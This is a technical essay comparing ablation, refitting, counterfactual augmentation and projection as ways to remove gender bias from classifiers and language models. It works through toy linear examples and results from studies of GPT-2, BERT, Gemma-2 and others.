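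Statisticians call a feature like za a *suppressor variable*. It doesn't predict the label by itself but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good diagnostic model must account for age. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a two-feature example, with x1 = s + d and x2 = d. The weights 1 and −1 recover the signal s exactly, but anyone who reads them as measures of importance will conclude that x2 matters as much as x1. Sex can also be a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes a model that diagnoses a disease more accurately by subtracting a sex-specific baseline from a measured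 marker.

On biased data, za is evidence about the profession, which favors a positive weight, but it can also correct z2, which favors a negative one. Solving the equations for general r shows that wa has the sign of r² + r − 1, so the two effects cancel at r ≈ 0.62. At that value, ablating za would change nothing, but flipping gender would still move the score by about 0.55 through z2. A zero weight on the concept feature is therefore not evidence that the model's score is independent of the concept.

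Subtracting one feature from another can remove the effect of gender completely. For a linear causal model, *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) derives a predictor of the form λ(X − βP), where P is a proxy for the protected attribute, such as a name, and β is the proxy's causal effect on the feature X. The paper also proves that withholding the proxy is enough if it affects none of the other features. The analogous method in the biography example is to use z1 and the difference z2 − za = Y + e2 − ea. Neither contains A, so their relation to Y is the same at every r, and least squares finds the same weights on biased and debiased data (0.357, 0.286 and −0.286 on the original three features). Flipping gender then has exactly zero effect, and accuracy is 91.0% in all four groups, almost the same as the debiased-data model's average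 of 91.2%. This method requires knowing that gender enters z2 and za with equal strength. Kilbertus and colleagues warn that regressing X on P does not generally reveal β, because the protected attribute can influence both.

Two theoretical results about debiased data seem to conflict on whether the best predictor uses the concept. *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) proves that, on data without the confounding, the best predictor depends only on X*, the part of the input that the concept doesn't affect. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021), Puli, Zhang and colleagues find that this predictor ignores features that carry only the concept but can use features that mix concept and label. Knowing the concept then improves the prediction further. The results differ because the first assumes that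 X* contains all the input's information about the label. With z1 and za alone, X* is z1. With z2 in the model, the noise in za prevents an exact separation, and Puli and colleagues' analysis applies. They also find that a predictor with mixed features can do worse than one with no inputs if the relation between concept and label changes enough. Their remedy is to train on debiased data and restrict the predictor to representations that, once known, leave the concept with nothing to add about the label. The pair z1 and z2 − za is one such representation.

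Ablating za leaves gender in z2. Linearly erasing gender from all three features, as in *LEACE* (2023), and then refitting on the biased data would overcorrect, with an effect of −0.47, because it would make the score uncorrelated with gender even though profession is correlated with gender.

### What refitting learns

The same formula explains why refitting helped in the two-feature model and did harm in the three-feature one. When a regression loses a feature, each remaining weight changes by the lost feature's weight times the coefficient that the remaining feature would get in a regression predicting the lost one. Econometricians call this *omitted-variable bias*. With two features, the best prediction of za from z1 is 0.4·z1, so refitting raises w1 from 0.328 to 0.328 + 0.4 · 0.430 = 0.5. With three, the best prediction of za is 0.074·z1 + 0.362·z2, and the lost weight is 0.137, so refitting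 adds about 0.010 to w1 and 0.050 to w2. Most of the added weight goes to the mixed feature because it still carries information about gender.

Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, uses the same formula to argue against refitting. In her made-up society, salaries follow the rule

salary = 1000 + 100 · (years of education) − 500 · (1 for immigrants, 0 for natives).

Because immigrants tend to have less education, a regression on education alone penalises low education more than the true rule does. Fitted to ten people, it gives 602 + 128 · education. Žliobaitė recommends fitting the model with ethnicity included and then replacing the ethnicity term with a constant, which gives 1000 + 100 · education − c. This is ablation without refitting, and the result equals a model trained on salaries without the ethnic penalty if c = 0. Otherwise it differs from that model only by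 the constant c.

In her example, unlike in the biographies, ethnicity affects the label itself. Removing the penalty changes how education and salary are related in the data, and refitting on the old salaries can't reflect that change. In the two-feature biography model, debiasing doesn't change the relation between z1 and Y, so refitting doesn't have this problem.

Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, reach the same recommendation, which they call "train then mask", from a definition of fairness. Under their definition, a classifier discriminates latently if it reverses the order in which the most accurate unrestricted classifier ranks two members of the same group. Refitting on z1 alone passes this test because it only rescales the scores, but refitting can fail when there are three features. The original model weights z2 1.16 times as heavily as z1,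 and the refitted one 1.32 times, enough to reorder some people of the same gender. However, the definition assumes that the original model ranks people correctly within each group. In the biography example the original model doesn't quite do so, since the debiased-data model gives z2 only 0.83 times the weight of z1.

Something similar may happen with real images. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) studies classifiers that first score an image on human-readable concepts and then predict the class from those scores. When retraining without some of the concepts gave poor results, the researchers suspected that the new weights leaked gender in a different way. They instead used the original model and set those concepts to zero at test time. Omitted-variable bias would produce such a leak, though the leak remains a hypothesis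 here.

### The data intervention that ablation does match

Refitting after ablation is equivalent to training on changed data, but the change is narrower than debiasing. Let A′ be a fresh coin flip for each biography, and rewrite a single line of the program that generates the features:

za := A′ + ea.

The mixed feature z2 still uses the person's actual gender, which still predicts profession. In terms of path-specific effects, the new program closes the path from gender through za but leaves the path through z2 open. In the new data, za is uncorrelated with everything else, so its weight is zero and the other two equations are the same as in the refitted model. The weights are (0.228, 0.302, 0).

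The equivalence doesn't depend on linearity or squared error. Write R for all the features from the frozen encoder except za, and take any predictor g(R, za) and any loss function. In the new data, za is independent of R and Y together, so the average loss of g is an average over the possible values a of za:

E[loss(g(R, za), Y)] = average over a of E[loss(g(R, a), Y)].

For at least one value of a, the loss is no higher than the average. Fixing za at that value gives a predictor that ignores za and has no higher loss than g. The best predictor on the new data therefore needs only R. Finding it means minimising the average loss over the joint distribution of R and Y, which is the same as in the original data. Refitting with za held constant is the same minimisation problem, so the two procedures make identical predictions if the solution is unique.

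The proof requires only that holding one input of an allowed predictor constant gives another allowed predictor, which is true of linear layers with an intercept and most other final layers. For resample ablation, the result is nearly immediate, because refitting on resampled values of za is the same as training on the new data. In a finite sample, the match is approximate because of chance correlations.

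Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove a related result for linear layers in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. Two projections that delete the same directions lead to the same predictions after refitting without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), even if they alter the rest of the representation differently. The predictions usually differ if the layer is refitted with such a penalty or not refitted at all.

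Counterfactual augmentation can produce either kind of data. Suppose the developers add a copy of each biography with the names and pronouns swapped and all other words, including "caring", unchanged. In the combined data, half of the texts with any given R and Y have feminine names and pronouns and half have masculine ones, so the concept feature is independent of the other features and the label, as it is when A′ supplies its value. Training the final layer on this *surface-only* augmentation gives the ablated model after refitting.

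*Full* augmentation also rewrites whatever else the person's gender influenced, including the words behind z2. Each combination of profession and gender is then equally common and has realistic texts, so the result is the debiased dataset with r = 0. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument for clinical notes, where the unwanted concept is the caregiver's writing style. If we had the note that every caregiver would have written about every patient, the expected loss on the augmented data would equal the loss on data in which caregivers and diagnoses are independent. In the biography example, switching from surface-only to full augmentation reduces the effect of gender from 0.60 to 0.12.

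Developers may not notice that they are making this choice. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) considers an editor who must revise a text so that it comes from a different locale. Whether the text's meaning should also change depends on whether locale counts as a cause of meaning. If editors decide this by intuition, it is hard to know what kind of robustness the augmentation provides.

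Other forms of augmentation change the label instead of the concept, and incomplete edits then cause a different problem. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) also uses population least squares to analyse this kind of augmentation, in which annotators edit each text just enough to reverse its label. If they change all the core features, the trained model ignores the spurious ones. If they change only some, each unedited core feature appears equally often with both labels, so it seems as uninformative as a spurious feature. In a version of the paper's model with standardised features, training on the edited data is worse than no augmentation if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the core signal. Joshi and He observed this in practice when they trained the language model RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows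 from another. On test pairs whose label depended on a negation, its accuracy was 69% after training on ordinary examples and 55% after training on examples that annotators had edited by inserting words.

### Conditions for a match with the debiased-data model

Let P be the distribution of the biased data and Q that of the debiased data. The ablated model after refitting equals the debiased-data model if each link in this chain of equalities holds:

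1. The ablated model after refitting is the best predictor from R under P. This requires that the developers *refit the final layer*.
2. The best predictor from R under P is also the best predictor from R under Q. It is enough that debiasing leaves the *joint distribution of R and Y unchanged*.
3. The best predictor from R under Q is also the best predictor from R and za together. It is enough that the concept is *isolated in the ablated feature*, meaning that za depends on nothing but A and its own noise, and R carries no information about A beyond what Y provides.
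4. The best predictor from R and za under Q is the debiased-data model. This requires that training the whole network on Q *would not have produced an encoder with other useful features*.

The third equality follows from the proof about redrawing za. Under Q, gender is independent of profession, so by isolation it is independent of R and Y together. Because za is also independent of R and Y together, the best predictor can ignore it.

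The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. For example, the two-feature model makes the right decisions without refitting, although its scores are too small. But each condition rules out a failure that the other three allow.

*Without refitting*, the first equality fails. The weight on z1 is 0.328 instead of 0.5, and it would be zero if the gender feature were perfect and noiseless.

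*If debiasing changes the joint distribution of R and Y*, the second equality fails. With z2 in R, the covariance between z2 and Y falls from 1.8 to 1 when r drops from 0.8 to 0. The distribution can change even when the concept is perfectly isolated. Suppose that 80% of the people in the biased data are nurses, and the developers balance the data so that half are. A model refitted on z1 with the original proportions has an intercept and labels everyone with z1 above −0.94 a nurse, while the debiased-data model's threshold is 0. Filtering also changes the proportions of the labels if one label is more common among the flagged examples. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which treats edits to representations, inputs and data as alternative ways to stop a language model from learning an unwanted concept, describes filters that drop or downweight training examples flagged by a concept classifier.

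*If the concept isn't isolated*, the third equality fails even when the original data has no bias. At r = 0 debiasing does nothing, so the second condition holds trivially. Refitting without za gives the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0), but the model trained on debiased data has (0.353, 0.294, −0.235). This comparison also separates the two causes of the mismatch in the table of weights. Refitting on debiased instead of biased data reduces the effect of gender from 0.60 to 0.40, and giving the model access to za reduces it to 0.12.

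Isolation can also fail in the opposite direction, when the ablated feature contains information about the label, as the feature that responds equally to "she" and "ward" does. If we replaced za with a feature equal to Y + A + noise (variance 0.25) and kept z1, training on debiased data would give the new feature a weight of 0.286, while ablation would discard its information about the profession.

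The fourth equality fails if training on debiased data would have produced a different encoder. Suppose the network would have learned another core feature, z3 = Y + noise (variance 1), from debiased data. The debiased-data model would then score biographies by (z1 + z3)/3 and be right 92% of the time. The biased encoder never computed z3, so no change to its final layer can raise accuracy above 84%.

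### When the encoder learns the core features anyway

Early evidence suggested that this last failure may be uncommon. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) tested networks that classify birds and rely partly on the background. These networks had learned the features of the birds almost as well as networks trained without the correlation. In another experiment with composite images, a simple classifier could still recover the core feature from the network's representation even when the network's own accuracy on the worst group was 0%. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) compared ordinary training with a method designed to protect the worst-off group. The method's advantage came largely from better weights in the final layer rather than better features.

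According to the theory in *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the core features only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones. Otherwise, training can leave the network with worse features than it had after pretraining. The biography example fails this condition, because za has a quarter of the noise of z1. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a small two-layer network trained on data where the core feature is the exclusive-or of two inputs and the spurious feature is linear, which makes it simpler to learn. The spurious feature eventually suppresses the core feature during training, and it inevitably dominates when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible, as it is in the dataset of female nurses and male professors.

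### Limited data and regularisation

All of these results assume unlimited data. With fewer examples than features, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the training procedure typically favors small ones. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that this alone can make ablation with refitting backfire. In one of their cases, the only training example has a target of 2, and its one core feature and two spurious features all equal 1. The smallest weights that fit are 2/3 on each feature. If the developers remove one spurious feature and refit, the weight on the other rises to 1. Khani and Liang also prove that removing a spurious feature isn't guaranteed to reduce the error, even when the dataset is balanced.

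Regularisation strength also affects how much the original model relies on gender. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) calculates how much of a spurious correlation a model learns under ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Around the penalty that gives the best accuracy on new data of the same kind, a stronger penalty makes the model learn *more* of the correlation. A developer who tunes the penalty for accuracy on held-out biased data should therefore not expect the tuning to reduce the model's reliance on gender.

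## Gender bias in language models: neurons, heads and features as mediators

It is easy to see which feature carries gender in a classifier with only three, but a language model has many thousands of internal numbers, so researchers first have to find the ones that matter. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) carried out the first large search of this kind in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. They studied GPT-2, which predicts the next word of a text and comes in several sizes. Each of its layers has neurons, which are numbers computed for every word, and attention heads, which carry information from one word to another.

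### Patching GPT-2

One of the prompts was "The nurse said that". Vig and colleagues divided the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it:

y = P(he | prompt) / P(she | prompt).

An unbiased model would have y = 1. In the worked example, GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 0.03 and "she" about 0.22, so y was about 0.03/0.22 ≈ 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised y to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in y, 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6.

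This edit replaces the word "nurse" with "man", whereas a counterfactual input would keep the nurse and make him male. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have y = 1 on the original prompt, but it should still predict "he" after "man", so its total effect would be about 12. Debiasing should therefore reduce this total effect, but not to zero.

Vig and colleagues calculated natural indirect effects by patching a neuron's value on the "man" prompt into the run on the "nurse" prompt, and direct effects by patching in the opposite direction. They used 2,873 prompts, made from 17 templates and 169 professions. When a profession was stereotypically male, they replaced it with "woman" instead of "man".

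They tested the attention heads on sentences like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". Here they compared the probabilities of the continuations "was screaming", which makes "she" the farmer, and "was caring", which makes her the nurse. The edit changes only "she" to "he", so it is closer to a true counterfactual. The sentences came from two existing collections, Winobias and Winogender. The total effects were:

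| Version of GPT-2 | Profession prompts | Winobias | Winogender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, untrained | 0.117 | 0.066 | 0.045 |
| Distilled | 130.9 | 0.118 | 0.081 |
| Small | 112.3 | 0.249 | 0.103 |
| Medium | 115.9 | 0.774 | 0.322 |
| Large | 96.9 | 0.751 | 0.364 |
| XL | 225.2 | 1.049 | 0.342 |

Vig and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to gender, perhaps because they imitate their training text more accurately. Results on the pronoun sentences mostly support the trend with size, but results on the profession prompts show no trend until the largest model.

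A few components accounted for most of the effect. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as patching all of them, and the first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. For the profession prompts, 4% of the neurons were enough, mostly in the word embeddings and the first layer after them. But when the researchers instead replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they", the effect was not concentrated in the early layers.

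These experiments all compare an internal edit with a changed input, and none changes the training data. They show that a few components are enough to produce the effect of the changed input. Removing those components may not remove the effect if effects interact, as they did at Berkeley. For the ten most influential heads, the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total, as in a linear model, so removing any one of these heads should reduce the effect by about as much as that head produces on its own.

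### The same analysis after debiased training

Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, repeated the analysis on the small GPT-2 after two kinds of debiasing. The first, counterfactual augmentation, swapped gendered words in the WikiText-2 corpus. The second, dropout, switches off random parts of the network during training, which weakens its associations between words.

The average total effect on profession prompts was 2.865 in the original model, 2.046 after augmentation and 1.858 after dropout. Dropout reduced the effect more, even though it uses no swapped text. Jeoung and Diesner list no control model trained on WikiText-2 without debiasing, so part of each reduction may come from that corpus rather than from the debiasing.

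Fine-tuning the original model to detect toxic comments reduced the total effect much more, to 0.122. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that fine-tuning can act as debiasing. But an untrained network had a total effect of 0.117 on the profession prompts of Vig and colleagues, so the fine-tuned model may instead have lost much of its ability to choose between pronouns.

The evidence partly supports the idea that changed training data act through the neurons an ablation would cut. The largest indirect effects were in the first two layers both before and after debiasing, and these layers also changed the most, but this doesn't establish that the same neurons were responsible. The attention heads changed more. The most influential ones were in layer 0 of the original model but in layers 1 and 5 of the augmented one, so an ablation based on the original model would miss the heads that matter after augmentation.

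Other measures of bias gave different results from the total effect. One tests how closely a model's representations link gendered names with subjects such as family or science. In one version of this test, augmentation raised the measured effect from −0.02 to 0.86. Jeoung and Diesner suggest this may be because the debiasing methods focus on pronouns and not on names. If so, this was a surface-only augmentation.

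Sae Lim, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Natural Language Understanding*, directly compared ablation with debiased training, though they studied word overlap rather than gender. They trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models tend to answer "yes" when the sentences share many words. To find the neurons responsible, they patched in average activations from sentence pairs with especially high overlap. They then set the 700 neurons with the largest indirect effects to zero.

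They also trained versions of BERT with methods that discourage the shortcut. *Reweighting*, for example, gives less weight to training examples that a deliberately biased model already gets right. The accuracies on HANS, a test set that exposes the shortcut, were:

| Training | No ablation | 700 neurons ablated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 59.4% | 64.1% |
| Reweighted | 62.0% | 65.9% |
| Combined with a biased model during training | 63.5% | 68.1% |

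Ablating random neurons in the ordinary model left its accuracy at 59.3%, so the choice of neurons mattered. The last layers had the largest indirect effects after every kind of training. The ablation added about four points of accuracy in both debiased models, which suggests that debiased training had not already blocked the same paths.

The ablation also made the ordinary model more likely to answer "no". On pairs with high word overlap, its accuracy rose from 42.6% to 59.6% when the second sentence didn't follow, but fell from 95.0% to 85.5% when it did. Two models with similar accuracy on HANS may therefore make quite different mistakes.

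### Ablating features in Gemma-2-9B

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) ablated features from a sparse autoencoder instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of many features, few of which are active at once. Shan and Mueller tested whether the instruction-tuned language model Gemma-2-9B could lose its stereotypes and still recognise demographic groups.

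The model was given lists of eight names or professions and had to label each item with a race, a gender or a level of education. For names, the score was the number of correct labels. For professions, it was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the labels were from a reference distribution and is zero for a perfect match. The reference was equal shares for race and gender, and official US statistics for education.

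In each layer, Shan and Mueller set 100 features to zero. They compared two main ways of choosing them. *Attribution* estimates how much removing a feature would change the probability of the model's answer. *Correlation* measures how closely a feature's activity tracks a demographic label. The divergences for professions were:

| Task used to choose the features | Label measured | Before | Chosen by attribution | Chosen by correlation |
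| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race of names | race | 0.910 | 0.599 | 1.125 |
| Gender of names | gender | 0.686 | 0.644 | 0.656 |
| Education for professions | education | 1.692 | 2.969 | 1.172 |

The best result was for race, where attribution reduced the divergence by 34% while accuracy on names fell only from 94.9% to 92.9%. The divergence fell sharply for engineers and sheriffs but rose for janitors and carpenters. For gender, the divergence fell by 6%, and most of the 41 professions didn't change at all. The reported changes for cooks, CEOs and supervisors account for nearly all of the drop in the average.

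In the education task, attribution increased the divergence by 75%. Before the ablation, the model assigned teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's 25% of the time. Afterwards it always chose a bachelor's. For counsellors, it went from choosing a master's 75% of the time to choosing a bachelor's 86% of the time. Shan and Mueller call this *prior collapse*, because the model falls back on the most frequent answer.

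The ablated features apparently carried information about what each profession requires, so they were core or mixed features for this task, in the terms used for the linear classifier. Features chosen for their effect on a prediction are likely to include such features, because attribution doesn't distinguish good reasons for a prediction from bad ones. The same loss is harder to detect in the race and gender tasks, because a model with no information about the professions would get a perfect score there by guessing evenly.

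Some features also affected more than one task. Ablating the features that attribution had selected for the gender of professions raised the education divergence from 1.692 to 2.266. The race result did not hold when the prompt was changed so that the model wrote the label before the item instead of after it. With that prompt, every ablation of race features increased the racial divergence and reduced accuracy on names.

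Shan and Mueller also ablated gender features in tests on Winogender. On the 240 sentences whose pronoun contradicts the stereotype for the occupation, ablating features chosen by attribution raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6%. Features chosen by the other three methods gave accuracies between 78.3% and 78.9%, so the choice of method made little difference. Ablating random features, like the random neurons in the BERT experiment, would have shown whether selection mattered at all.

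These experiments compare the ablated model with the original and with fixed reference distributions, so they don't show whether training on balanced text would have produced the same answers.

### Later components compensate

Even when an ablation removes exactly the right component, it may give a misleading measure of that component's direct effect on the output. Suppose a component adds 1 to the score for "she", and a later component responds by subtracting 0.4. Deleting the first component also removes the later one's response, so the score falls by only 0.6, which understates the first component's direct contribution.

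McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They measured each layer's importance in two ways while the model completed factual statements. First, they converted the layer's output directly into a score for the predicted word, which gives the layer's direct effect. Then they replaced that output with the layer's output on another prompt and measured the change in the final score.

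For most layers and prompts, the second number was smaller, even though replacing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers that use it, which should make the number larger. In one example, when the researchers ablated the attention heads in layer 18, the contribution of those in layer 20 grew. Some late layers that normally lower the predicted word's score also lowered it less. Dropout can't explain this, because the model was trained without it.

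Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, used a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data to measure how much the model compensates when individual attention heads are ablated. It compensated for many heads in the later layers, but only partly, so ablating them still changed the output slightly.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components were already counteracting the ablated component before its removal, whereas the term "self-repair" suggests that they switch on when something is missing. Four language models judged statements as true or false, and each statement had a counterpart with the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons, which the paper calls the core, carried more than half of the effect on the verdict.

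The researchers set the core to different values along the line between its activity on a statement and on the counterpart. They call the position λ, with 1 for the normal value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the counterpart's value. For a later component r, they then measured its contribution to the verdict and fitted a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ.

Lines fitted to the contributions at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted those at ½ and −½ well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. A component that switched on only when the core's signal was lost would give a flat line followed by a jump. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A negative slope means that the component opposes the core's signal during normal operation and stops doing so under ablation. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task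 and selected components associated with words about truth and falsity, so other components may behave differently.

In mediation terms, this kind of compensation is an indirect path with the opposite sign. Changing the input would also affect the output along that path, so compensation doesn't make patching in the counterfactual value give a different result from changing the input. But it is a problem for researchers who use the size of an ablation's effect to decide which components carry a concept.

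Ablating components one at a time can miss some that matter. Earlier researchers had documented eight backup heads in GPT-2 small, which become important when three primary heads are ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well two rankings distinguish these backup heads from the other remaining heads. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone placed a backup head above a random other head 60% of the time, not much better than chance. Ranking them by how much their effect grew after the three primary heads were ablated raised this to 94%. A similar approach for gender bias would be to ablate the strongest components, measure the rest again, and then ablate any that have become important.

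### Replacement values the network never meets

An ablation also has to replace the original activity with something. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, call zero a somewhat arbitrary choice, because later parts of a network may rely on the average output of earlier parts as a constant. In their experiments they used mean and resample ablation, and expected resampled values to be more natural because the model had produced them.

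The scale that Ahmad and colleagues use shows how much the choice can matter. If m is the midpoint between a neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the counterpart minus its value on the original, then replacing the activity with v gives

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives λ = −2, which overshoots the counterpart's value. On the false statement, Δ has the opposite sign, so setting the neuron to zero gives λ = +2 and doubles the signal instead of removing it. Replacing the neuron's value with the mean, 2, gives λ = 0 on both statements. But for another pair with values 2.6 and 2.2, the same replacement gives λ = −2 on the first statement. Patching in the matched counterpart's value avoids this problem because it always gives λ = −1.

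Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that a patch that copies some coordinates of one natural activation vector into another can produce an unnatural vector. For example, if the natural vectors fill a disc of radius 1, copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. If the natural vectors fill a convex region, every such patch stays inside it only if the region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

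Grant and colleagues also tested three methods in language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, passing the activity through a sparse autoencoder, and patching along learned directions. All three moved the activity away from its natural distribution. The autoencoder did so even with none of its features ablated. This matters for the Gemma-2 experiments because Shan and Mueller defend zeroing features by arguing that it is equivalent to mean ablation when the autoencoder is well trained.

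Because gender and profession are confounded in the dataset of female nurses and male professors, changing the gender feature alone unavoidably produces a combination that never occurred in training. A real biography of a male nurse would do the same, so an unfamiliar state isn't necessarily a mistake. Grant and colleagues stress that whether such a state is harmful depends on what the experiment is supposed to establish. For instance, if its difference from familiar states doesn't affect the rest of the network, conclusions about the output are safe.

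Their example of a harmful case is a small network with two classes, A and B, and a hidden unit that computes

max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4).

For the four natural inputs, the sum inside the brackets is 0, 0, −1 and −2, so the unit is always silent. Adding the average difference between the classes to the two B inputs makes the network classify both as A. For one of them, though, the sum becomes 0.5, and the decision changes only because the unit becomes active. The network never normally uses this route to the output, so that change doesn't confirm that the difference carries the class.

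In an extended version of the network, the same edit produces the expected class in some contexts and an unrelated third class in others. An ablation that passes every test on one kind of text can therefore cause errors on another. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far an intervention moves the network's activity and test the intervention in different contexts.

Grant and colleagues also propose reducing the distance between patched and natural vectors. While learning which directions to patch, their method penalises patched vectors that are far from the average of natural ones with the same combination of concepts. In a synthetic task, this reduced a measure of the distance between the two distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and the patches were equally accurate. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that hidden routes stay inactive.

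The method also needs natural examples of the combination the patch is meant to produce. In their language-model experiment, the dataset had few suitable examples, so they generated new inputs. For the biographies, that would mean writing texts about male nurses, which developers could just as well use for counterfactual augmentation.

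## Projection that damages a classifier which never used the concept

To ablate a neuron or a feature, researchers first have to know which one carries the concept. In projection methods, they use labelled examples to train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the concept from the network's representation, then delete the direction the probe relies on. But if gender and profession are correlated in the data, a probe for gender may rely partly on profession.

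### Null-space projection and amnesic probing

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced the best-known version, *iterative null-space projection*. For a concept with two values it works like this:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept from the representation h. Its output depends on h only through w · h, where w is a vector of weights.
2. Use linear projection to remove the component of every h along w. What remains lies in the *null space* of w, so the probe's output is the same for every text.
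3. Train a new probe on the projected representations and project again.
4. Stop when no new probe beats guessing the more common value every time.

One round is rarely enough, because several directions usually carry some information about the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds to remove gender from a set of word vectors. This reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at recognising the words' gender associations from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85%, since the method is designed to stop only linear classifiers. They used 300 rounds on BERT representations of biographies, and each round removes a dimension.

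Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned the procedure into a test of what a model uses. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Elazar and colleagues therefore remove a property and run the rest of the model on what is left. If the model does its task worse, they infer that it was using the property. They tried this on BERT's last layer, where the model's accuracy at predicting words was 94% before any removal:

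| Property removed | Directions removed | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after removing as many random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical dependencies | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine-grained parts of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Beginnings of phrases | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

They conclude that BERT uses the first four properties at this point but not the last, although a probe could identify the beginnings of phrases 85% of the time.

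Elazar and colleagues checked whether projection had also removed information that merely correlates with the concept. They gave the model the correct value of the concept and retrained the final layer. Accuracy returned to 92.7% for fine-grained parts of speech but only to 73.8% for dependencies, so in the second case the projection had removed something else. This check is less informative when the task's labels correlate with the concept. If gender matches profession for 80% of people, a classifier given the gender can predict the profession correctly 80% of the time, even if the projection has removed all information about profession.

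### A classifier that removal should leave alone

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, devise a test with a known right answer. They train a classifier only on examples that share one value of the concept, such as biographies that are all about women, where gender can't help predict the profession. This "clean" classifier has already been trained on debiased data, so correctly removing gender shouldn't change it.

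Kumar and colleagues begin their explanation of what goes wrong with a lemma about the probe. If the representation consists of separate concept features and task features, and the concept features alone separate the two values of the concept perfectly, the probe gains no accuracy from the task features. But training often leads towards a *max-margin* classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. They prove that such a probe still puts weight on the task features if those features also predict the concept among the examples nearest the boundary. Suppose a probe ignores the task features, and we then give them a tiny weight. This increases the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples, and the other examples are far enough away that the change doesn't make them the new nearest ones at a smaller distance. The margin has therefore grown, which means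 the original probe wasn't the max-margin one.

A made-up example with two features shows the consequences. Positive values stand for nurses and for women, and the people who break the pattern have strong gender cues.

| Person | Profession feature | Gender feature | Profession feature after one projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Female nurse, weak gender cues | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Female nurse, stronger cues | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
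| Male nurse | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| Male professor, weak gender cues | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Male professor, stronger cues | −1 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Female professor | −1 | 3 | −2 |

The sign of the gender feature gives everyone's gender, and the nearest people are at distance 1 from the boundary. A probe that weights both features equally also gets everyone right, with a margin of √2 ≈ 1.41, the largest possible. Projecting along this probe's direction turns the profession feature into half the difference between profession and gender. Before the projection, a clean classifier that uses the sign of the profession feature recognised every nurse. Afterwards, it still recognises the male nurse but calls the female nurse with stronger cues a professor. Kumar and colleagues illustrate their result with a similar picture, in which a fair profession classifier becomes unfair after one projection.

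This round leaves only one number per person, and no refitted classifier can recover the profession from it with a single threshold. The number still carries information about gender, because it is zero or negative for women and zero or positive for men. The next probe therefore detects gender in it, and the second projection sets everything to zero.

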